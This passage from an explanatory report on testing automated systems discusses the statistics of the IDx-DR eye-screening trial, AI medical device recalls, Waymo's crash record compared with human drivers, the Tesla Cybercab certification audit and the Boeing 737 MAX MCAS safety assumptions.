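| Share of patients with usable images | none | none | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

The first two columns of figures are easy to confuse. Under the statistical plan, the trial succeeded if it ruled out a sensitivity as low as 75% and a specificity as low as 77.5%, and it did so comfortably. Abràmoff and colleagues also report that the system exceeded its targets of 85% and 82.5%. The sensitivity estimate did exceed its target, but its interval extends down to 81.8%. Under the warehouse robot's rule, which requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 85%, IDx-DR would have failed on sensitivity and passed on specificity. To pass on both with the same sensitivity, the trial would have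 needed around 900 people with the disease, and it had 198. The thresholds were set before the trial, so they weren't changed to fit the result, but "exceeded 85%" sounds more certain than the data allow.

The accuracy figures cover 819 of the 892 participants who completed all the procedures. Another 40 had no complete grading from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above 75%. The software rejected the photographs of the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. A clinic that treated "no result" as "nothing found" would miss those ten, so the label includes an instruction to retest such patients or refer them.

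The fall from 97% in the laboratory to 87% in clinics has several likely causes. In the laboratory, experts graded the same photographs that the software saw, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss. In the clinics, beginners took the photographs, and the patients were ordinary ones. A buyer who had only the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 of every 100 cases, but in clinics it missed 13.

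### Missed cases and needless referrals among 1,000 patients

The effect on a clinic depends on how common the disease is. Among the 500 participants in the analysis whom the clinics did not select for high blood sugar, 97 had more than mild retinopathy, or about 19%. At a prevalence of 20%, the results for 1,000 patients with usable photographs would be:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
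|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 174 | 74 | 248 |
| Told to return in 12 months | 26 | 726 | 752 |

The software would miss 26 people and refer 74 others needlessly. The confidence intervals allow for between 18 and 36 missed cases and between 58 and 94 needless referrals. At a prevalence of 10%, the software would miss only 13 people, but about half of its referrals to specialists (84 of 171) would be needless, even though its accuracy is unchanged.

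In the trial, the software flagged everyone at the more severe grades, including all 16 people with the most advanced form. Of the 25 people it missed, 24 had the lowest grade that counted as "more than mild". It did less well on swelling at the centre of the retina, flagging 16 of the 19 people whose scans showed it. The specialist readers had found only six of those 19 from photographs alone, so a trial without the scans would not have revealed this weakness.

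As with document search, the alternative to the automated system is also imperfect. In three earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. The comparison is rough because the patients were different, but the system's 87% looks more impressive against these figures than against a perfect score.

FDA judged the risk from missed cases acceptable partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and another screening would give a second chance to find it. But many patients will not return after 12 months, since poor attendance is the problem that IDx-DR is meant to solve. Repeat tests on the same eye also tend to give the same result. In a separate study of 24 people, three operators using two cameras took ten sets of photographs of each person, and for 23 of them every usable set gave the same result.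 This consistency is desirable in a medical test, but it means a second screening will probably find a missed case only if the disease has got worse.

### Novice operators as part of the test

Existing clinic staff took the photographs, and each had to declare that they had never photographed an eye. They received one standard four-hour course on how to take the pictures, improve poor ones and submit them to the software. FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, adds that each trainee had to document successfully photographing ten people before the trial. Nobody received further training once the trial began.

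Human-factors testing checks whether the intended users can operate a device correctly in realistic conditions. IDx had revised its course and instructions over three rounds of such tests, and then used the trial itself as the final round. The target was for beginners to obtain four good photographs from at least 80% of patients, and they did so for 96%. About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, but nearly a quarter needed at least three retries, and the same share needed drops to widen their pupils.

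The trial tested the system with novices, like those it is sold to, rather than with experts, so the accuracy figures include the mistakes of people with four hours of training. The figures also reflect help from the software, which reports within seconds that a photograph is poor and recommends drops after three failed attempts. Because every operator took the course, the 96% figure can't separate the effect of the training from that of these prompts. It also doesn't measure how well clinics make sure that patients with a positive result see a specialist, which is their other job.

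### FDA's special controls

Special controls are requirements that FDA attaches to one class of device, in addition to those for all devices. The rule for retinal diagnostic software was still in force on 13 August 2026, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It covers all three of the IEEE requirements:

- For effectiveness, makers must test the device under the expected conditions of use and report sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results, each with a confidence interval. They must also measure how much results vary between users and between cameras.
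- For competence, they must provide a training programme and carry out human-factors tests of its effect on users' performance.
- Against misuse and failure, they need a hazard analysis, a process for managing cybersecurity weaknesses, and safeguards against operator failures and incorrect patient reports.

Makers must also write a protocol that defines which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The label must describe the clinical test and its results, and warn against using the system to screen for other diseases.

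The rule sets no minimum sensitivity or length of training. The targets of 85% and 82.5% applied only to the IDx trial, and FDA can accept different ones from later applicants. This allows for devices that serve different populations, but patients cannot learn from the rule how well an authorised device must perform.

### Use outside the tested population

The label limits IDx-DR to adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one camera, the Topcon NW400. The FDA set the minimum age at 22, as in the trial. Review of Optometry lists patients who should not have the test, including those with blurred vision, floaters or earlier laser treatment, whom the trial also excluded. The list adds pregnant women with diabetes.

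Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. The image-quality check can reject a blurred photograph, but a photograph does not show whether a patient is pregnant or has started to see floaters, so staff have to ask. A clinic under pressure to screen more people could easily skip these questions, which would be foreseeable misuse in the sense used in the first section.

Patients may also take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy. IDx-DR tests for only one disease. According to its label, it does not screen for glaucoma, which people with diabetes may be more likely to develop. In the trial, the reading centre noted a possible sign of glaucoma in 11 people, and the software gave six of them a negative result. The software was working as intended, but a negative result could lead a patient to skip the examination that would have found the glaucoma.

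### After authorisation

Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a paper on how AI changes the doctor-patient relationship. The company also accepts contractual liability for the diagnosis, which is unusual and gives it a financial reason to avoid missing cases.

The best evidence of benefit concerns access to screening. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100% in ACCESS, a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues. Most young people are below the minimum age on the 2018 label, so the result does not directly apply to the patients the label covers. Screening also saves sight only if people with positive results then see a specialist and receive treatment, and the 2018 trial did not measure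 either.

Accuracy is harder to track once the system is in use, because a specialist will notice when the software refers a healthy patient, but no one looks at the photographs again when it misses a case. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes this as a drawback of removing the clinician, since the system no longer receives continual feedback. The remedy from document search would work here too. A clinic network could send a random sample of negative cases to specialist readers to estimate how many cases the software misses. In the example above, about 3.5% of negative results were wrong, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 35 missed cases, enough to reveal a serious decline in accuracy.

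A March 2025 review gives reason to expect some decline, because it found that AI programs with strong results before release frequently do worse in varied clinical settings (cited in Healthcare Brew, 2025). A health service that keeps its own records can check such systems on a large scale. Researchers tested EyeArt, a competing system, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England and measured a sensitivity of 95.7%. This figure cannot be compared with IDx-DR's 87% because the English study used a different reference standard.

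### A sepsis alarm without a trial of this kind

Epic, which supplies electronic health records to hospitals, built a model that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals adopted it widely before outside researchers tested it. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), the model was in more than half of US hospitals, and it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

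The sepsis model's sensitivity was therefore 33%. If 70 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would catch 23 of them and raise 180 alerts, about seven in eight of them false. So many false alarms would encourage disuse, as with the warehouse robot's sensor. A trial like IDx-DR's, with a sensitivity threshold of 75% fixed in advance, would have stopped the model before any hospital bought it. The comparison is slightly unfair, because sepsis develops within hours and doctors disagree about when it starts, whereas a retina can be photographed without hurry. The threshold for sepsis could therefore be lower, but the model should still be tested against one.

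### Recalls and missing evidence

Lee and colleagues looked for a pattern behind such failures by matching 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall records up to November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

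The odds were also 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault. The study relied on public summaries, so makers may have tested some of the devices with "no reported validation" without publishing the results. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

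*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis that followed 903 devices up to August 2024, suggests that the link is weaker. Of these devices, 43 had a recall. Before adjustment, recalls were again more common among devices without a clinical study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%). After adjustment for other features, the estimated risk within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with almost entirely overlapping ranges around the estimates. Whether the product combined software with hardware mattered far more. Missing evidence is a plausible warning sign, but neither study shows that a trial would have prevented the recalls.

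Ren and colleagues also found that problems with use, including failure to use a device as its maker expected, were the type most often reported for recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43. This finding supports FDA's decision to require a test of operators as well as software for eye screening.

Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 AI devices with FDA clearance or approval by December 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial, and only three to a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The others may still have been tested. Ren and colleagues list a clinical performance study for 505 of their 903 devices, though many such studies run the software on stored data. The standard for "patient outcomes" is also high. The IDx-DR trial would not meet it, because it measured whether the software agreed with expert readers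 rather than whether patients kept their sight.

### Software changes and FDA policy in 2026

The FDA's general policy is still less demanding than its rule for eye screening. Abulibdeh and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the agency's guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them, even for high-risk technologies. Most AI devices still reach the market through the 510(k) route, so a product can be cleared because it is similar to an older one that itself had little clinical evidence.

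Software also changes after approval, and a trial of one version is weaker evidence about the next. The protocol that IDx wrote in 2018 therefore defines how large a change must be before the company has to return to FDA. Version 2.3 of IDx-DR went back for its own clearance, which FDA granted in June 2022. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the company ran at eight clinics in 2023 for LumineticsGo, a newer product that uses a handheld camera and only one photograph per eye.

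In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of a device lists intended changes and the tests each must pass. FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then release those changes without a new application. The eCFR definition of at least one class of device, software that takes measurements from medical scans, includes such a plan. FDA finalised non-binding guidance on these plans at the end of 2024. TechTarget says the guidance is meant to simplify approval.

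The plans allow a maker to correct a known weakness in weeks, but the maker, rather than FDA, checks each later version. The thresholds in the plan therefore have to be as firm as those of the original trial. For an eye-screening system, a plan might require every new version to match the old sensitivity on a secret set of photographs. That would be a fair test of a better algorithm but would not be enough for a new camera or a shorter training course, because stored photographs cannot show how well a beginner would take new ones.

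## Driverless taxis and how much driving proves safety

IDx could test its eye-screening software on 900 people because roughly one in five had the disease. Road deaths are far rarer. People in the United States drive about 100 million miles for each one, so driverless taxis could be five times as dangerous as human drivers and still cover millions of miles without killing anyone.

Engineers class driverless taxis as "Level 4" automation, which means the system does all the driving within set limits on location, road type and weather. Unlike Tesla Autopilot, it does not need a driver to watch the road. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs such taxis in several US cities and publishes more data about them than its rivals do.

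### The rule of three

Suppose that each mile carries the same small probability p of a death. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n trials with no event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/n. The inspector of the warehouse robot used this rule to rule out a success rate above 1% after 300 failed attempts.

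In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 (NHTSA, 2026), which reduces the distance to about 272 million miles. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles. But 272 million is the fairer figure, because the rate for the first half of a year can be lower than the rate for the whole year, as it was in 2025 (1.05 compared with 1.10).

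All these distances are minimums, because they assume a perfect record. At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Meeting these requirements shows only that the cars are no worse than the average driver. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%.

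The calculation also assumes an unchanged system used in an unchanged way, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a mailing-list exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Driverless taxis get new software and move into new cities, so miles driven three years ago are weaker evidence about today's cars.

Injuries are a more practical measure than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is no higher. The evidence on driverless taxis is therefore strong for injuries but weak for deaths.

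### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. It calculates that number from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most.

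Two further choices make a large difference. Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles and counts toward each driver's record. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police. It does not adjust the human rates for crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injury.

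| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
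| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Injury, one vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The intervals can be calculated from Waymo's counts by treating the human rate as exact, which is reasonable because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. But the intervals do not account for errors in how that rate was estimated. For example, without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injuries would be about 74% rather than 82%.

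Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, at 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. For that mileage, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The reductions have therefore persisted as the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the crash descriptions that companies had to send to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, and excluded the 78% they judged too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. They made no assumption about how many crashes human drivers leave unreported. The study is a preprint and has not yet passed peer review.

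Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test. Its rate was 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the confidence interval for that figure includes no difference.

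Results for categories with few crashes are inconclusive. Over 50 million miles, Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one. The interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high, so this was too little driving to establish whether Waymo's rate was better or worse. This does not contradict the 86% reduction in the table, which covers five times the distance and only crashes with injuries.

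The two comparisons agree less well on how often human drivers are in injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.49. The correction for unreported crashes and the extra weight on busy districts could explain much of the gap. Comparing Waymo's rate of 0.67 with the IIHS figure lowers the reduction to 55%, which is still large. This comparison is unfavorable to Waymo because its count includes slight injuries that a human driver would never report.

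### What the data show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. As a rough check, the IIHS data show 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on comparable streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been in about six fatal crashes over their 271.3 million miles. The 2.2 figure is higher than the national death rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice.

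Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category contains three crashes, so at most three of the crashes for which it has a police report were fatal. At least two were fatal, both in 2025, and in both another road user hit the Waymo. If human drivers' true rate is 2.2 and Waymo's were the same, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would be about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The chance of three or fewer would be about 15%. The record therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes but does not prove it, and one fatal crash more or fewer could change that conclusion.

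Waymo's researchers have also gathered indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replacing one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations help find weaknesses, but they cannot include the new kinds of crash that driverless cars might cause.

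### Objections to the comparison

The data come from Waymo. It has to report crashes to NHTSA, and anyone can download the reports and repeat the analysis, as the IIHS researchers in effect did. But no national rule requires companies to report mileage, so Teoh and colleagues had to use the figures Waymo chose to publish, and they could not calculate crash rates for its competitors. They want NHTSA to require every operator to report its monthly mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concludes in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

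The average human driver may also be too low a benchmark. Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows the effect of replacing the driving that people actually do. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would require their mileage as well as their crashes, and nobody records that mileage. Waymo has used simulation to compare its software with an attentive driver. In an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, it also had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than drivers of newer cars. Drivers of newer cars are not necessarily careful, however, so the study answers only part of the objection.

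The results also apply only to the roads and weather in the data. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo excludes freeways from its comparison because it has driven few miles on them, and none of its five cities gets much snow. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day either. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are generally higher, the benchmark may be too strict.

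A driverless taxi is empty on its way to pick up a passenger, and nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Empty cars lower the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the fall in crashes that deploy an airbag is just as large.

### School buses

Every figure so far counts crashes. A car that does something dangerous without hitting anyone adds a mile to the record and nothing else.

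In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By late November the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had counted 19 similar violations by Waymos, at least five of them after the company said it had updated its software. In December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles, which meant installing a new version. Violations in Austin continued, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, opened its own inquiry. The board is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor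 injuries.

None of the known school bus violations injured a child, so Waymo could truthfully cite its low rate of pedestrian injuries while its cars repeatedly broke a rule meant to protect children on foot. The few seconds a car spends beside a school bus barely affect an average over all miles.

Testing this behaviour would take far fewer miles, because each encounter with a school bus counts as a trial. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied encounters without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Waymo could stage many of these encounters on a closed track before it sends a car near a school, but only if someone has thought to test for school buses.

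### Safety cases and who checks them

Waymo's safety case is a structured argument that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. Engineers break that claim down by hazard, set an acceptance criterion for each, and collect evidence from simulation, test tracks and the road. Waymo uses mileage only afterwards, to check its predictions. A good safety case for Austin would include the claim that the car stops for school buses, the test results supporting that claim, and a plan for responding if a bus camera records a car failing to stop.

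UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover, including hazards, software changes, maintenance and interaction with people. It sets no required mileage or maximum crash rate, so the maker has to justify its own thresholds. Because the maker writes the case and has an incentive to find it convincing, an assessor independent of the engineers looks for gaps in the argument. US federal law does not require a safety case, and no federal agency has to approve one before a service opens.

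Britain plans to require approval before deployment. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must set safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average driving, and mileage alone cannot show that a car meets it, because nobody knows how many miles careful and competent drivers cover or how often they crash. The authorities will have to judge how the car behaves in particular situations, for example by asking whether a careful driver would have slowed down beside a row of parked cars. As in a driving test, examiners can disagree about these judgements.

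In January 2026, a UN working party agreed the draft of the United Nations regulation on automated driving. The regulation requires makers to submit a safety case, open their safety management to audit, pass track and road tests, and monitor their vehicles after release. In countries that use type approval, a public authority checks compliance before sale. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

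Safety cases and mileage are both needed. A safety case can cover a rare hazard before anyone is hurt, but it misses whatever its writers overlook. Driving on public roads can reveal hazards that nobody predicted, but only by exposing the public to them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that releasing imperfect cars early might save more lives overall, because they would improve faster, but that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry. Something similar happened to Waymo's competitor Cruise, which ended driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

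### Self-certification and the Tesla Cybercab

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA does not test vehicles before sale, as a type-approval system would require, but it can investigate them later. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* explains that a maker may not legally certify a vehicle if, with reasonable care, it would know that the certificate is false or misleading.

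On 3 September 2026 Tesla began a commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The first fleet had just over 40 cars. Tesla had certified that they met every applicable federal safety standard, and NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the day the service began. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the data behind the certification, as well as how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply to the car.

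The braking standard is the hardest for the Cybercab to meet, because it requires a foot control and the car has none. Other standards refer to controls, mirrors and warning lights for a driver. Tesla could argue that rules about a driver's foot make no sense in a car without a driver. Abraham reports in *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin* that NHTSA has begun to rewrite several of these rules, but the existing ones stay in force until it finishes.

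Tesla could have asked NHTSA for an exemption from particular standards, which the agency can grant a maker for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon's Zoox did this for its own taxi without a steering wheel. Its commercial exemption, from July 2026, covers parts of eight standards, and in return Zoox had to remove its claims of full compliance. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* points out that Tesla sought no exemption, so it has no limit on the number of vehicles, but NHTSA could reject its reading of the rules.

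On 10 September NHTSA followed the audit with an order containing 21 questions, which Tesla had to answer under oath. One is whether Tesla fitted a temporary steering wheel and pedals for the certification tests and then removed them. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, puts the maximum penalty for failing to answer properly at $139 million. The penalty accrues at $27,874 per violation per day, so a single unanswered question would take more than 13 years to reach the maximum. The original deadline was 30 September, according to dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026). Tesla replied by a later deadline of 30 October and asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that only a guide for emergency crews is public and that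 NHTSA has not found any violation.

The audit will not determine whether the Cybercab drives well. The federal standards mostly concern equipment, such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and a car could meet all of them even if its software ignored red lights. NHTSA handles driving behaviour separately, through its powers over defects. In October it began evaluating a petition, supported by three video links, alleging that Tesla's taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

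Texas has also required operators to hold state authorisation since 28 May 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích*. To get it, they declare that they comply with federal rules, carry insurance and show that a car can bring itself to a safe state. The state can suspend a service that endangers the public. But the declaration about federal rules adds little when the operator has also certified its own compliance at the federal level.

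### Remote assistants

Driverless taxis still have human operators, who work remotely. When a Waymo encounters a situation it cannot interpret, such as a road partly closed by firefighters, it can send images and a question to a remote assistant. The assistant supplies information or suggests a route, and the car keeps driving itself. Remote operation, in which a person steers or brakes from a distance, requires different skills and a very reliable connection. NHTSA's crash data do not distinguish remote assistance from remote operation, and Teoh and colleagues recommend that they do.

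The remote assistant's competence can decide the outcome. In one of the Austin cases, in January 2026, the car stopped for a school bus and sent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The software had rightly referred the uncertain case to a person, but that safeguard failed. Someone who joins a scene through a camera, without having seen the previous minute, has less information than a driver would, and also has a queue of other requests to handle.

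In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, and that around half of them worked in the Philippines. They need a driving licence and are trained in US road rules. One assistant for every 43 cars may be plenty on a normal day. If each car requests help every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, only about 13 assistants are busy at once. But if a power cut disables traffic lights and a third of the fleet requests help every five minutes, 100 assistants are needed at once. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 did produce a backlog of requests, and Waymo's cars stood still in the streets. A fleet therefore needs either enough assistants for its worst hour or cars that can manage safely without an answer.

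Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. A stronger check would mix planted requests with routine ones, as in the test for warehouse supervisors. The company would then publish how often assistants tell a car to go when it should wait, and how often they hold it back needlessly. Britain's Act provides for licensing companies that run vehicles with no responsible person on board, and a regulator could use the licence to demand these results.

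Passengers and emergency crews also operate the cars occasionally. A Cybercab passenger can press a button to stop the car and speak to an employee, and the guide for emergency crews describes how they can move the car from its touchscreen once a camera has checked their identity. A firefighter may need to do this for the first time at night, in the rain. Unlike Waymo's assistants, firefighters do not work for the company that runs the cars, so it cannot order them to take its course, and the procedure has to work for people who have never seen it.

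## The Boeing 737 MAX and what pilots were assumed to do

Unlike firefighters who may have to move a driverless taxi, airline pilots must qualify on an aircraft before they fly passengers in it, and they are checked regularly afterward. Boeing relied on that training when it designed the 737 MAX, which entered service in May 2017. The company's safety analysis assumed that if one automatic function went wrong, the pilots would notice and correct it almost at once. The function went wrong on one flight in October 2018 and on another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

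### A function that relied on one sensor

The MAX has larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, and they sit higher and farther forward. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, published a review when it let the MAX fly again. According to that review (FAA, 2020), the new engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow near a stall and in sharp manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

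MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed again five seconds later. Repeated pushes could add up to more than the pilots could counter by pulling on the column.

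On Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's column began to shake at take-off, warning of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every push except the last few, which they only partly corrected.

Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, credits a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit. He recognised the problem and told the crew to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The captain left this out of the maintenance log, so the next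 crew did not learn of it.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them four months later, but MCAS had already pushed the nose down twice. The aircraft was still out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Flight data suggest that they later turned the trim motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived.

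### The assumption about reaction time

Before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing had to assess how dangerous it would be if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated this fault "major" in normal flight. The scale runs from "minor" through "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic", and a higher rating requires a more reliable system.

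The rating depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the fault and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately (in practice, within about four seconds) to relieve the force on the column, and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

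Those few seconds made a large difference to the required reliability. Under the usual guidance, a major fault may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one may occur no more than once in a billion, and a single failure must not be able to cause it. Suppose that a fault occurs as often as the "major" rating permits, and that one crew in 100 fails to control it. There would then be a crash every 10 million flight hours, which is 100 times the limit for catastrophic events. Meeting that limit would require that no more than one crew in 10,000 fail. Demonstrating this would take about 30,000 simulator trials without a failure, by the rule of three from the section on driverless taxis. Real sensor faults may be rarer than the rating permits, but the example shows how much the safety argument depended on an untested assumption about how often crews would fail.

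Boeing's simulator tests left out most of what the crews would face. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, and the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have made the column shake and triggered warnings about speed and altitude.

Boeing also had evidence that pilots could be slow to respond. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a simulator test in which one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, and the outcome was "catastrophic". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* adds that Boeing changed neither the design nor the training in response. One slow pilot does not establish a failure rate, but even if the other 99 pilots in a group of 100 had reacted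 in time, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about one in 4,000, which is too high for the example above.

### Several alerts at once

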